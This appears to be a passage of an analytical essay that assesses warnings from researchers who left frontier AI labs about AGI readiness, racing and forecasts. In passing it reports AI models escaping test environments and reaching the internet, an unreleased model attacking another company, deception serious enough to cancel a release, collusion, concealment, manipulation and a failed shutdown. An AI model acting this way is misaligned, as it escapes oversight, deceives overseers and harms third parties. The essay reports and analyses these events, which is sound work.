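The record on resilience is mixed. The British government's latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. But after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, ministers had to promise a review of whether the new rules should cover government services. In the United States, the administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut CISA, the federal agency for cyber defence, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now.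 This is ordinary administrative work that requires no breakthrough in alignment, which supports the view that resilience is achievable and neglected.

The leavers and the three authors disagree mainly about how much time there is and which dangers matter most. The argument from slow adoption is weakest where nobody has to wait for permission. Criminals do not retrain staff or consult a regulator before using a new model, and neither do the labs, which are the first to use their own systems. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests harmed other companies before any customer had adopted them.

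Slow institutions also delay preparation. The habits that keep a ministry from adopting AI for five years may keep it from securing its computers for just as long. The United States has had more than two years since Brundage's post to properly fund one small institute, CAISSI, and the request for more money came only in 2026. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could reply that this is why they want reform. But their argument is reassuring only if institutions can prepare faster than they adopt AI, and CAISSI's history is evidence against that.

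The deepest disagreement is about harm that nobody can undo. Resilience works by limiting damage and repairing it. A government can restore a benefits system from a backup and pay people who lose their jobs. Robinson and Coxon were worried about losing control of AI altogether, after which there might be no one able to repair the damage. Better defences would still help, since an AI that cannot break into other computers has fewer ways to escape. Whether they would be enough depends on how capable the AI becomes, and the three authors do not assume it will become as capable as the leavers fear.

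## Whether the warning is a forecast, and how it has fared

People who are unprepared for something today may be prepared by the time it happens. A student who has not revised in January is not ready for a June exam, but that alone is no reason to expect the student to fail. In October 2024, Brundage wrote that nobody was ready for AGI, but he left open whether anyone was on track to be ready. Being on track matters more, because AGI cannot cause harm until it exists.

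### Ready now and on track

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in two, four, six or eight years, and people start preparing today. If the preparations take five years, they finish in time only if AGI arrives in year six or eight, so the chance of being ready is 1/2. The chance goes up if the work takes less time or if AGI comes later.

| Preparations take | AGI arrives in year | Dates that leave enough time | Chance of being ready |
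|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 6, 8 | 1/2 |
| 3 years | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 4, 6, 8 | 3/4 |
| 5 years | 4, 6, 8 or 10 (a two-year delay) | 6, 8, 10 | 3/4 |

Nobody is ready today in any of these cases, so "nobody is ready" is not a forecast on its own. To make it one, someone must also estimate how long the preparations will take and how soon AGI could come. Finishing the preparations two years sooner helps as much as delaying AGI by two years, so someone who asks for more safety research and someone who asks for slower development may both be worried that AGI will come before the preparations are finished.

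Estimates of when AGI will arrive vary widely. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades the forecasts of another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, lists several. Elon Musk expected AGI by the end of 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave it about a 50 percent chance by 2030. In February 2026, about 2,000 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance at 25 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033.

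A five-year programme of preparation that began when Brundage left OpenAI would end in late 2029. Based on the Metaculus figures, it would have roughly a 3/4 chance of finishing before AGI arrives. If the work began only in December 2026, the chance would be between 1/2 and 3/4. But such estimates change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism in 2025 about early dates for AGI, after which many experts suddenly began predicting, in early 2026, that AI would soon improve itself explosively.

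Estimating how long the preparations will take is even harder. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Nobody can say how long a plan will take to carry out before it exists.

The example also treats preparation as one project with an end date, which is not how every lab sees it. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, explains in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* that his team often plans between three months and five years ahead rather than trying to foresee every problem AI will ever cause. A lab that works like this is on track if it keeps solving problems before the next model makes them dangerous. It might never need to be ready for superintelligence in advance, but it would be in trouble if a problem took ten years to solve.

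Being unready for AGI would not necessarily lead to catastrophe. If the chance of being unready when AGI comes is 1/2, and an unready world has a 1/5 chance of catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is 1/10. Someone can therefore think the labs have an even chance of being unready and still expect to survive.

### Adler's argument about racing

Adler went further than Brundage, because he gave a reason to expect that the preparations will be late. He wrote that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time", where "one" is a solution to alignment. His argument has four premises, though he left the second unstated:

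1. No lab has a reliable way to align AGI.
2. Finding one takes time.
3. Competition makes AGI arrive sooner.
4. Competition pushes even careful labs to cut corners, so they make worse use of the time they have.

The effects of competition compound. In the example, if a race brings every possible arrival date for AGI forward by eighteen months, preparations that take five years finish in time in only one case out of four. If the labs also neglect safety so much that the preparations take seven years, the preparations never finish in time. These numbers are invented, but the example helps explain why Adler could be "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI even if he thought AGI was some years off.

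Nolan reported a small piece of evidence that competition speeds up the labs. On the day Adler posted, Altman responded to news of a cheap and powerful model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by saying it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. A leading lab changed its schedule because of a rival, as Adler's argument would lead one to expect, though a few early product launches do not prove that AGI will come sooner.

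Brundage gives the best explanation of the corner-cutting. He wrote in his farewell post that companies have no reliable way to check how safe their competitors are being, so each assumes that the others will cut corners, or will promise not to and later change their minds. This can happen even if everyone is sincere. A company that could prove it was being careful would give its rivals one less reason to hurry, which helps explain why Brundage later founded an institute for safety audits.

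Adler called the situation "a really bad equilibrium". In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. If he was right, replacing the managers of one lab would achieve little, because the new managers would face the same pressure. Coxon's complaint was similar. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not say it was fake.

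Adler gave no argument for the premise that finding a solution takes time, though his warning depends heavily on it. More years would help with research that depends on patient thought. But if researchers can learn how to align very capable models only by experimenting on them, a slower race would mostly delay those experiments.

### Objections to the racing argument

Stronger models can also help with safety research, so a race might shorten the preparations as well as the time available for them. Suppose a race brings AGI forward by eighteen months, but better models cut the preparations from five years to three. The chance of being ready is then 1/2, the same as without a race.

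The same models also help to build their successors, which brings AGI closer again and weakens this objection. Labs also have to be able to trust the models' help. Kanchwala reports that Engels pointed to models that had colluded with one another, concealed their actions and manipulated people. He didn't think the individual incidents were especially dangerous, but he took them as evidence that current systems are not aligned well enough to build smarter versions of themselves. A lab that used such a model for safety research would need people to check its results, which would limit how fast the research could go.

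Shah described another bottleneck to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. A lab has to produce a single model that meets perhaps 100 requirements at once, and a change meant to make it safer can interfere with others in ways nobody anticipated. Even if AI came up with safety ideas ten times faster, engineers would still have to make them all work together in one product.

Another objection is that it matters who wins. People at Anthropic justify racing this way, according to Coxon's account in Fortune (2026). A careful company that reaches AGI early could well be better prepared than a careless one that reaches it late, and it could set standards that others copy.

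This works only if the careful company stays careful while it races. Adler thought competitors would make that very difficult. Anthropic's weakened pledge to pause is some evidence for his view, because the company made the pledge depend on what its competitors do instead of spreading its own standard.

The labs could also agree to slow down together, and they have a reason to if the current equilibrium is bad for everyone. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could probably bring about a slowdown if they agreed. He listed lab chief executives, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China.

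By September 2026 some lab leaders seemed willing to slow down. The News International's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns autonomous AI could wipe out humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and that Altman and Musk backed him. Lab employees had already asked the US government to help pace AI development in their July letter. The signatories included senior staff from all the major Western labs, according to the newsletter of Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic.

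However, a company can support a joint slowdown without changing anything until the others agree to one. Irving complained that lab chief executives "only want to do the non-unilateral things". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on 7 September that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. About ten days earlier, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

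The American government was not helping coordination either. President Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and dismissed the industry's call for regulation as a "hoax". Coordination is a good answer to the claim that the race *must* end badly, but in December 2026 it was not yet a reason to think the race had slowed.

Shah also disputes the argument's underlying assumption that advanced AI will develop disastrous aims unless developers work very hard to prevent it. Most people who work on AI safety share that assumption, but Shah told Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that this happens by default. If he is right, a world that reaches AGI without a solution to alignment still has a good chance of avoiding disaster. He runs the part of Google DeepMind where Chughtai and Engels worked, so three people with access to much the same research drew quite different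 conclusions from it. Shah's objection doesn't refute Adler's argument, which concerns the chance of finding a solution in time, but it makes that argument much less frightening.

### Chughtai on running out of time

Chughtai's post is the clearest warning about time. He left Google DeepMind in July 2026 and explained why on X in mid-September, writing that he believed AI could kill everyone and that people "might be running out of time" to prevent it. He had started in the field in early 2022 and found the progress in AI's abilities since then staggering. He thought those abilities were improving faster than the understanding of how to reliably align AI with what people want.

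In the worked example, the chance of being ready starts at 1/2 and can rise or fall while "nobody is ready" stays true. Suppose two years pass without AGI. The three remaining dates are now two, four and six years away. If people have used the two years well, a five-year preparation has three years left and will finish in time in two cases out of three. If they have wasted the two years, it still needs five and will finish in time in only one case out of three.

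Roughly two years had also passed since Brundage's post, and the evidence on how the labs used that time is discouraging. The Future of Life Institute's top grade for existential safety was no higher in July 2026 than in late 2024. In March, Windows on Theory (2026), the blog on which Boaz Barak of OpenAI writes, described AI's abilities as still improving exponentially. Outside graders may miss progress inside the labs, but Chughtai worked on this problem inside one and was no more encouraged than they were.

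He wrote that AI had the potential to kill everyone and that time might be running out, but he did not predict a disaster. He thought people could still navigate AI safely if they coordinated to avoid "this manic race between AI companies". The News International quotes him as wanting development to go at "a speed that society can handle". Engels, who resigned at about the same time, treated it as an open question whether the industry is on track to solve alignment at all, and planned to study this, among other things, at METR.

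### Scoring the predictions

Some of the other leavers made claims that are easier to check, although most of them are not yet due.

| Who and when | Prediction or demand | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage, October 2024 | Dozens of companies will have AI capable of posing catastrophic risks | "Next few years at most" | Not due, and the number is unproven |
| Brundage, December 2024 | Companies need to improve safety culture and processes dramatically | End of 2025 | Apparently missed |
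| Brundage, December 2024 | Companies will deploy AI that exceeds people in nearly every cognitive domain | A few years | Not due, and already true of some domains |
| Campbell, November 2024 | Current safety methods might not suffice for much stronger AI | Within the decade | Not due, but the methods have already had serious failures |
| Adler, January 2025 | Racing makes a timely solution to alignment less likely | None | No solution so far |
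| Coxon, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone, in the view of the people building it | End of the decade | Not due |
| Engels, September 2026 | AI could cause serious harm | Within five years | Not due |
| Chughtai, September 2026 | Time to avoid disaster might be running out | None | Impossible to score |

If "the next few years at most" means three years, the deadline for Brundage's prediction about dozens of companies is October 2027. The best evidence for it so far involves only a handful. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and accessed the internet without permission. A model that escapes a test may not be able to cause a catastrophe, and these are three of the richest AI companies in the world, so the incidents show little about how far dangerous abilities have spread. METR lists twelve developers with safety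 policies for frontier models. "Dozens" means at least twice that many, and having a safety policy doesn't show that a developer has a dangerous model.

Brundage's demand for better safety culture is the only item in the table whose deadline has passed. The labs appear to have missed it, since OpenAI and Anthropic both lost control of models the following summer and Robinson described a broken culture at OpenAI in October 2026. But nothing irreversible has happened in the eleven months since the deadline, so either Brundage set the date too early or the consequences take longer to appear. The record so far supports his low opinion of the labs but slightly weakens the case that time was as short as he thought.

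Events so far have supported Campbell's warning fairly well. Within two years, OpenAI had to cancel a major release because the model was too deceptive, and the containment failures came before that. These events don't prove that the usual safety methods will fail when it matters most, but she claimed only that they might.

Part of Coxon's claim can already be checked, because he was reporting what the people who build AI believe. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that three Anthropic researchers, including Coxon, went public with such fears within a day. This is good evidence that he wasn't inventing the mood at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about AI builders in general, since Shah, who is one of them, sees no compelling case that AI ends up with catastrophic goals by default.

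Engels said there was a real chance, though hard to quantify, of serious harm within five years, but it is unclear what would count as serious harm. Unless he meant something much worse than a hacked company, his prediction is too easy to fulfil, since AI had arguably already caused serious harm when he wrote this.

### If AGI has already arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared on X that AGI had arrived.

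Huang is an unreliable source on this question. He had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*). In August, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. He also has a commercial interest. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, as he mentioned in the same post, and another 400,000 were due to come online soon.

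He may still be right. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, and Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

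Others were unconvinced. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus but accuses him of moving the goalposts, because several of the abilities he now demands look more like superintelligence.

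If AGI means AI that matches or outperforms people at most work, it is harder to test for than skill at games, because much work is messy, with unclear goals, difficult customers and missing forms. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. It describes experiments that try to measure the gap, including a real café and a real shop whose AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

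If Huang is right, the answer to the question Brundage left open is that nobody was on track in 2024 to be ready for AGI. It would have come 23 months after Brundage's post, close to the earliest date in the worked example and too soon for either a three-year or a five-year preparation to be complete. The labs were still losing control of their models that summer, and Pachocki called the world unprepared the day after Huang's declaration. Kokotajlo would also deserve some credit for telling Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI.

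But AGI would then also have arrived in an unprepared world without causing a catastrophe, at least in its first three months. That would count against the view that the arrival itself was the moment of danger. It would count less against Coxon, who warned about self-improving superintelligence, or Brundage, who never thought there would be a single such moment. Astra's abilities are the same whatever people call it, so the fairest way to judge Brundage's warning is to ignore Huang's label and ask whether the labs can safely handle Astra and its successors.

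### How the leavers judge their own warnings

Kokotajlo has done the most to check his own record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". He went through it with the interviewer Clara Collier, who published the conversation as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. She found the story "frighteningly accurate", and he thought it had held up better than he expected.

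The story's most accurate predictions were about technology. He expected companies to move from simply making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering, and they did. He predicted AI agents that could use computers for 2025 and useful AI assistants for 2026. He also expected safety researchers to set up situations in which an AI could benefit from treachery, get confusing results and argue about them. He told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

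He was much less accurate about politics. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet that would split into separate systems for rival ideological groups by 2026. He admitted to Collier that this had basically not happened, though he thought the effects of bots and propaganda were very hard to measure. He also overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories, but underestimated how many people would be talking to chatbots in 2026. He expected hundreds of millions, and by his account the number is in the billions.

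Warnings about readiness combine two forecasts, one about what AI will be able to do and one about how badly people will cope. Kokotajlo's record is relevant because he was impressive on the first and too gloomy on at least one important part of the second. One forecaster's mistakes don't show that the other researchers who left are also too gloomy, but they do suggest giving more weight to what such people say about AI than to what they say about how others will cope.

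Kokotajlo's later forecasts have moved in both directions. AI 2027, a scenario he and his colleagues published in 2025, describes superhuman AI agents that could take control from humanity. By February 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, according to a reader's comment under a post by the AI Futures Project (2026), the group Kokotajlo founded. At that pace, a year in the scenario takes about eighteen months.

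He then moved his median estimate for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group defines this as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition is useful because it depends on what a company would be willing to do rather than on whether a machine merits a particular label. Later that year, in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again and expressed somewhat more confidence in them.

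All of this concerns how fast AI is advancing. Kokotajlo originally warned that OpenAI and the world were not ready, and better forecasts of coding ability cannot settle whether he was right.

Brundage has become more alarmed. In October 2024 he left open whether the world was on track to be ready for AGI, and two years later he talked of extinction-level risks. He evidently doesn't think events have made his first warning look excessive.

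Adler's later views are harder to determine. Labenz explains in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* that Adler started a newsletter on how to make AI go better and was one of twelve former OpenAI employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He is unlikely to have done either if he had stopped worrying about OpenAI. But neither action shows whether racing makes a solution less likely, as he claimed, and a person who has resigned in public has an obvious interest in having been right.

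### What would count against the warning

Critics have long complained that nothing could prove such warnings wrong. An August 2025 post on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX compares AI "doomers" to the leaders of UFO cults, who change the date whenever the aliens fail to appear. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. If Newport remembers this correctly, the engineer was wrong, and anyone who counts the successful warnings should also count this failure.

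A forecaster can fairly change a date if he published the old one and explains the change. Kokotajlo has done this, moving his dates both earlier and later. People who predict catastrophe are also not the only ones who change their positions. *AI 155*, a weekly round-up of AI news, complains about "constant goalpost moving" over both what AI can do and how safe it is.

Another post on the same OKX page argues that the doomers have already got one prediction wrong. It says they expected one leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models have ended up with similar scores. This is a fair objection to people who predicted a single runaway winner, but not to Brundage, who thought that dangerous abilities would spread to dozens of companies. He is more likely to be right if the leading models stay close together.

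The complaint does hold for the vaguest statements. Chughtai's warning that time might be running out has no date, and Sharma's claim about wisdom has no measure. The others could fail in ways that people can recognise:

- "No lab is ready" would be false, for a stated level of AI, if outside auditors hid faults in models of that level and a lab reliably found the faults and kept the models contained.
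- "The labs are not on track" would look wrong if they passed harder versions of that test with each new model, before releasing the model or giving it to their own staff.
- Adler's claim about racing would lose much of its force if the leading labs slowed down for a year and alignment research went no better than before.
- Brundage's prediction about dozens of companies would fail if evaluators could find only a handful with such models in October 2027.

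No lab has publicly passed a test like the first one. Adler's claim would be the hardest to test, because the labs would first have to reach the kind of agreement that he thought competition prevented.

Survival is only weak evidence against a forecast that gives disaster a low probability. Suppose someone cannot decide whether the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is 10 percent, close to Hubinger's estimate, or practically zero, and considers the two views equally likely. If ten years pass safely, the probability they give the 10 percent view should fall only from 50 percent to about 47 percent, since that view also implied that people would probably survive. If the choice were instead between 90 percent and practically zero, a safe decade would reduce the probability of the 90 percent view from 50 percent to about 9 percent. A safe decade would therefore be strong evidence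 against anyone who is sure of disaster, but very weak evidence against people who, like Coxon, said only that it could happen.

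## How much an insider's warning should count

Most of these forecasts will not come due for years, so readers must decide in the meantime how far to trust the people who made them. The usual case for trusting them is an argument from testimony, which treats a person's word as evidence:

1. People who worked at a frontier lab saw things that outsiders cannot see.
2. Leaving and speaking out cost them something, so they probably meant what they said.
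3. Their warning is therefore evidence that somebody is unprepared.

The departing researchers' inside access makes it more likely that they were right, and what they gave up by leaving makes it more likely that they were honest. The argument needs both, because a warning can be wrong if the person giving it is either badly informed or dishonest. It also assumes, though people seldom say so, that the researchers had no other strong reason to sound alarmed and that they reached their views separately, since otherwise ten warnings are worth little more than one.

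### What the leavers could see

Brundage wrote in his farewell post that there "isn't actually a large gap" between what AI can do inside the labs and what the public can use. He expected to lose access to some information by leaving, but thought there was plenty of public information to justify urgency. If he was right, an outsider who followed the released models closely in October 2024 knew nearly as much as he did about how capable AI was.

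He had a strong sense that people in the industry find it easier to feel AGI coming, but he did not know why, since they were using much the same models as everyone else. He had a few hypotheses but did not list them. Perhaps employees work with each new model all day and notice a trend that occasional users miss, in which case their alarm is well founded. Or perhaps they pick up the mood of colleagues who all expect AGI soon, in which case outsiders should discount their alarm.

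The gap between private and public models mattered more by the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face and the public heard about it only afterwards. Insiders also have a lasting advantage in knowing how a lab behaves. Nobody can find out by using ChatGPT whether the safety team had enough time before a launch or whether managers ignored its advice. An insider's word should therefore count most on a lab's conduct and least on when AGI will arrive or whether it will kill everyone. Robinson's first-hand account of OpenAI's launches should count for more than Coxon's well-informed opinion on the odds of human extinction.

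Few of the ten had worked at more than one frontier lab, so most, unlike Coxon, could not compare their employer with a rival.

Researchers who leave also cannot repeat much of what they saw. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI parted with three alignment and safety researchers shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Achiam objected that it all depended on the kind of information, which OpenAI had not explained. Whoever was right, anyone writing an exit statement that month had a good reason to leave out the details. Readers then get the conclusion without the evidence and have to rely on the writer's judgement.

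In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. Several exit statements fit this prediction, including Campbell's and Chughtai's, which both hedged their main warning with "might".

### What leaving cost them

Kokotajlo took the clearest financial risk. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company, and had been prepared to lose about $1.7 million in shares, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

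For most people who leave, the sacrifice is harder to judge. Employees of technology companies typically earn their shares over several years, and those who resign usually keep what they have earned and give up the rest. By 2026 even the shares they kept could be worth an enormous amount. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, wrote that many of the two companies' employees would soon be billionaires or worth tens of millions.

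Some readers were therefore cynical about Robinson's essay. 凤凰网 quotes one who wanted a rule requiring anyone who announces that they are leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, described the essay as the work of a man who had made enough money from AI to say what he liked about it. Others compared Robinson to the former Facebook employees who criticised social media after profiting from it.

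The cynics have a point about sincerity. Someone with few savings who gives up $2 million shows much more conviction than someone who gives up the same amount but already has $30 million. But Robinson's defenders answered, also correctly, that people without money often cannot afford to tell the truth, and that a speaker's wealth does not make a statement false.

Disclosing shareholdings would be useful, though not only in the way the critics had in mind, because shares can influence a person in either direction. A former employee who still owns a large stake in OpenAI will lose money if a warning frightens investors, so giving one goes against their own interest. One who has sold everything has little to lose, and one who has bought into a competitor might gain. Readers would need the same information about people who call the warnings exaggerated.

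Leaving can also bring rewards other than money from shares. A well-known resignation attracts readers, invitations and donors, and Brundage has since raised millions for his institute. That doesn't show he left for these rewards, since he now has less access to the labs and presumably a smaller salary. Because leaving brings both gains and losses, outsiders can rarely calculate how much someone lost overall.

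### Is the warning an advertisement?

凤凰网 reports that some of Robinson's readers suspected "guerrilla marketing" for OpenAI's share sale, reasoning that making AI sound huge and frightening is a form of hype. Brundage looked forward to being independent partly because people often dismiss claims of rapid progress as hype when they come from the industry.

The theory is plausible, but it explains what companies say about themselves better than what departing employees said. A customer may well assume that a system powerful enough to threaten civilisation can also handle the accounts, and a company that calls its AI dangerously powerful might attract investors. But Leike, Robinson and Coxon all wrote something closer to "our safety culture is broken", which gives investors reason to expect accidents, lawsuits and new regulations.

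Coxon said that senior people at the labs sound calmer in the press than in private. This amounts to denying that they exaggerate the danger to sell a product, because people doing that would sound more alarmed in public. Hubinger, who is still at Anthropic, backed him up, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Critics who already distrust both men will not find this decisive, since a marketer would also claim to be sincere.

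The warnings from Kokotajlo and Campbell are better evidence. Neither makes sense as an advertisement, because both were first addressed to colleagues, who were not customers and knew the company well enough to spot an exaggeration.

A sincere warning can still have the effect of an advertisement. Coxon may have persuaded some investors that Anthropic's models are extraordinary, but that has no bearing on whether Anthropic is ready.

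### Shared beliefs

A different suspicion is that many of the leavers believed in AI catastrophe before they joined a lab. Josh Marshall takes this view in *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, published on Talking Points Memo, the political news site he founded. He distrusts both people who celebrate AI and people from the "REL world", his name for the circle he associates with fears of existential risk. He had been looking for someone outside both groups who had seen what the labs were doing, and he thought Robinson might be that person.

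Marshall gave two main reasons. Robinson's background seemed to be in universities, Washington and policy institutes, and he said he had joined OpenAI in 2023 as a sceptic about both triumph and doom. After three years there, he could no longer be sure that the arguments for catastrophic risk were wrong.

A change of mind like this is better evidence than a belief the person always held. Suppose a committed believer in AI catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of issuing a warning if the lab is unready and an 80 percent chance if it is ready. The believer's warning then favours "unready" by only 9 to 8. If a sceptic's chances are 20 percent and 5 percent, the sceptic's warning favours "unready" by 4 to 1.

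Marshall, however, thought it would be hard to work anywhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions, and he noticed some of them in how Robinson talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior" in an interview with Ezra Klein. This is close to Brundage's puzzle about why AGI feels nearer inside the industry. Evidence may have changed Robinson's mind, or three years of working alongside OpenAI's staff may have. Marshall also points out that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist and that his job was to explain the models to informed outsiders, so he depended on colleagues for some of what he knew. His warning deserves the most credit where he pointed to particular events, such as the failed shutdown, because those do not depend on his outlook.

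Marshall's method also has a drawback, because a reader who treats a whole circle as unreliable will ignore many of the people who have studied the subject longest. Brundage wrote that some people would use his connections to effective altruism to dismiss his work, although he had often criticised the movement and did not consider himself a member.

### Ten warnings or fewer?

Four of the six people in the table of exit statements who were leaving OpenAI had some connection to one another's warnings. Campbell was Brundage's colleague, and Adler and, apparently, Robinson commented on drafts of Brundage's farewell post.

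Commenting on a draft does not mean agreeing with it, and Altman commented too. Robinson also wrote two years later, about events that had not happened when Brundage left. But these four people had discussed the same questions with one another, so their shared conclusion should not count as four independent warnings.

If Adler adopted Brundage's opinion, his warning adds almost nothing to Brundage's, but if he already held that opinion and Brundage's example only gave him the courage to publish it, his judgement is still his own. The same applies to the cluster of warnings from Coxon, Engels and Chughtai, since people can decide together when to speak without copying each other's opinions.

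### A worked example

Imagine a lab with 100 safety staff. If the lab is prepared for more capable AI, each has a 3 percent chance each year of leaving with a public warning, because some people will always be mistaken or unhappy. If the lab is not prepared, the chance is 6 percent. There would be an average of three warnings a year at a prepared lab and six at an unprepared one.

| Warnings in one year | Chance if prepared | Chance if not prepared | What the number favours |
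|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.25% | Prepared, by about 20 to 1 |
| One or more | 95% | 99.8% | Almost nothing |
| Exactly three | 22% | 9% | Prepared, by 2.5 to 1 |
| Exactly six | 5% | 16% | Not prepared, by about 3 to 1 |

Hearing only that a safety researcher quit with a warning should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the lab is prepared, because at least one such warning was nearly certain either way. A total of three warnings would even be mildly reassuring, since an unprepared lab would usually produce more.

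The figures for exact numbers come from the Poisson approximation, a standard formula for counts of rare events. If the average is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* events is *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>*m*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!. Dividing the chance for an average of six by the chance for an average of three gives 2<sup>*k*</sup>*e*<sup>−3</sup>. For six warnings, this is 64 × 0.0498, or about 3.2, which raises an initially even chance that the lab was unprepared to about 76 percent.

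The warnings are weaker evidence if the leavers influenced one another. If each person who decides to resign persuades one colleague to go too, six warnings reflect only three separate decisions. The ratio then falls from 3.2 to about 1.8, and the reader's probability falls from 76 percent to 64 percent.

The result depends even more on the rates, which are invented. If the chances were 1 percent and 2 percent, six warnings would favour "not prepared" by more than 20 to 1. If they were 5 percent and 10 percent, the same six would favour "prepared" by more than 2 to 1. Nobody knows the real rates, because there is no sample of labs known to be prepared. The pool of potential leavers also changes. After Adler's warning, there were no prominent readiness warnings from people leaving OpenAI for more than a year and a half. The company might have improved, or the most worried people might already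 have left.

Counting resignations is a poor way to judge a lab. One departing researcher who describes a failure others can check provides better evidence than several who say only that they are worried.

### People who did not leave

Employees who stay are not necessarily satisfied. They may be worried but think they can do more from the inside, or they may want to keep their shares. In July 2026, many of them stated a view publicly.

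*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement by employees of frontier AI companies, appeared on 28 July. According to Willison, it soon had 1,324 signatures. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) describes the signatories as verified and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral among their employers. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leike also signed, more than two years after leaving OpenAI.

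The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

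This is a claim about readiness, and it is more precise than Brundage's because the signatories named the missing capacity. It is also narrower, because they did not say that their own companies were unprepared, and they asked for the means to slow down later rather than for a slowdown now. Some went further in their personal comments. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that "AI is progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for", and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive.

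However, employees risked very little by signing. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so OpenAI's employees were not defying their employer. Anthropic's employees signed alongside their chief executive. The request also suits the companies, since the signers are asking a government to do something about a race that the companies are running. And because signing was voluntary, a random sample of 200 lab employees would have given a better estimate of how many agree than the 1,300 signatures do.

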